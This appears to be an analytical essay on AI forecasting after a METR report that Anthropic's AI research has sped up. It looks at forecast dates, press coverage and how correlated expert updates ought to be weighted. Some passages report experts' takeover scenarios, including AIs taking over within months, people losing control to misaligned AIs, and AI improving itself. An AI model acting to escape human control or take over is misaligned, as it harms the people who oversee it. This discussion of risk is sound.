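| Full model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's usefulness per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

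The full model gives the earliest date partly because it assumes AI will keep speeding up AI research. Its dates moved later when the forecasters also assumed a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

This table largely omits METR's range. If AI caused 80% of the overall acceleration, the AI-driven part would be about 1.24 times for an overall acceleration of 1.3 times, and 2.6 times for an overall acceleration of 3 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a result at the bottom of METR's range would not have surprised him. When a model gives a measurement less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong.

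Lifland and colleagues repeated METR's range, wrote "if they're right", and warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. They gave TED-AI, their version of AGI, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. But in the title of their post, they wrote that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "after all".

They also judged one measure, how much AI is speeding up progress, to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group's August grade for events in general was still 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but someone who hears "five months ahead" could easily think the whole scenario is running early.

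Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for AI progress to double. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress without more experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to roughly 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

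The same arithmetic magnifies the uncertainty. Under the half-and-half assumption, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 2.6 to 25 for labour, even before Cotra's last adjustment. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain, but 10 is much more memorable than 1.3.

### What the newspapers kept

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Huamani, opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR's baseline was the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The article says that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks", that redactions limited what METR could communicate, and that METR's team had some internal disagreements. The Independent's version, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, describes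 the report in a subheading as "peppered with caveats" and explains why METR might have overestimated the acceleration.

Infobae stated the doubling as fact in its headline, but its article gives the range of 1.3 to 3 and discusses the redactions at length. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* prints the confidence interval under the label "Pace of progress has doubled". Another label reads "No bottlenecks", but METR had said only that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, and that it was not confident about this because its understanding had changed several times.

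This reporting was much better than the coverage of Kokotajlo's revised dates in January. METR had put its main number and its range close together in the summary, where journalists would easily see them. Headlines and labels conveyed the uncertainty least well, and many people read nothing else.

### When five experts are one piece of evidence

Many people revised their forecasts after METR's report. Besides the AI Futures Project, thezvi discusses Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano, who now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. To a casual reader, this looks like one expert after another reaching the same conclusion.

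Suppose five experts each think there is a 20% chance that a SAR arrives in 2027. Then a report comes out that is three times as likely to appear if a SAR will arrive in 2027 as if it won't. Each expert's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, and all five announce the new figure.

A reader who also started at 20% might treat the five announcements as separate evidence and triple the odds five times, reaching 243 to 4, or 98%. The right answer is still 43%, because all five experts relied on the same METR report, and a mistake in it would affect them all.

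If one of the experts also had unrelated evidence that doubled the odds, that expert would say 60%, and a reader who learned of the evidence should too. Experts who read the same report can also find errors in it, so their agreement is some evidence that the report is right if they were able to check the work. In this case, Anthropic had redacted most of what they would have needed to check it.

The real forecasters also overlapped in other ways. Cotra's post thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on one of his main assumptions. He was then struck that three methods of forecasting an Automated Coder had "independently" given nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The methods used different data, but Kokotajlo had guessed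 the inputs to all three. The group admitted that it might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its views, though it had mostly tried to pick them before looking at the results.

Several rows in the table of SAR dates also share a source, because Anthropic supplied the index scores, the automation figures and the staff surveys. Cotra found it striking that the estimated tenfold labour speed-up was so close to the twelvefold one staff reported, but the two numbers are not fully independent because METR had seen those surveys before it settled on its overall judgement.

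Several news reports can likewise come from one source. ETV Bharat in India, KSL in Utah (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*) and The Independent in Britain all ran versions of the same Associated Press story. Anyone who has just changed a forecast could usefully ask what they would believe if METR had never published.

### Who should have moved, and how far

thezvi thought some people were overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and put the chance of a SAR that year at somewhat under 50%. Others, in thezvi's view, were correcting a mistake they should have corrected months earlier. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and a later document gave about 1.7. Someone who had believed those figures had little reason to be shocked by 1.9.

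That criticism is fair of anyone who ignored the companies altogether. But it was reasonable to give more weight to an outside group with access to the data, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors like to hear that progress is speeding up. METR in fact thought Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration.

Some people who discounted the companies' numbers explained why. In February Anthropic's researchers said AI made them about twice as productive, and by April they said four times. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out that the survey was informal, that heavy users of AI were more likely to answer it, and that METR had previously found that programmers badly overestimated their own gains. Greenblatt put the true increase at about 1.6 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic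 employees 4x more productive* called a real fourfold speed-up very unlikely, but its full title includes a commitment to "radically shorten" timelines if the speed-up were real. When forecasters say in advance what would change their forecasts, readers can check later whether they followed through.

METR's chart also allows a milder interpretation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew it and found that a one-off jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well. METR had ruled out a jump with no later change in the growth rate, but not this combination. Separating the jump from the later growth matters for forecasts because a jump that has already happened adds nothing to next year's growth. If AI caused 80% of the remaining speed-up, the AI-driven pace would be about 1.5 times the old one instead of 1.7.

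The finding may also not extend far beyond tasks with clear answers. Even if the pace really has doubled, the next doubling may not follow.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%.

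Their disagreement looks much larger in their dates than in their probabilities. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, in Patel's summary, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But moving Erdil from 20% to 50% would only raise the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, which would take a single piece of evidence slightly stronger than the report in the example above.

The figures also helped them locate the disagreement, which Erdil traced to the *software-only singularity*. This is the idea that AIs could keep improving themselves very quickly with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. Each generation would use those resources more efficiently, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. METR's report is only modest evidence on that question, because it covers one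 year in which Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

The two agreed that even 20% is high enough that society needs a serious plan, and that nobody has one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but Kokotajlo's group wants a pause or a substantial slowdown.

Different probabilities can produce exactly this pattern. If a measure costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 10%, so both men should support it. If it costs a third of that loss, only Kokotajlo should. But the figures of 50% and 20% don't show that the two men also disagreed about how AIs far more powerful than humans would treat people, and whether the fact that today's AIs mostly seem nice is much evidence of that.

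Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he did not think everyone would probably be dead by then, but that people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless companies slowed down substantially. He called full automation of AI research in 2027 "slightly more likely than not" and said it might take until 2028 or 2029.
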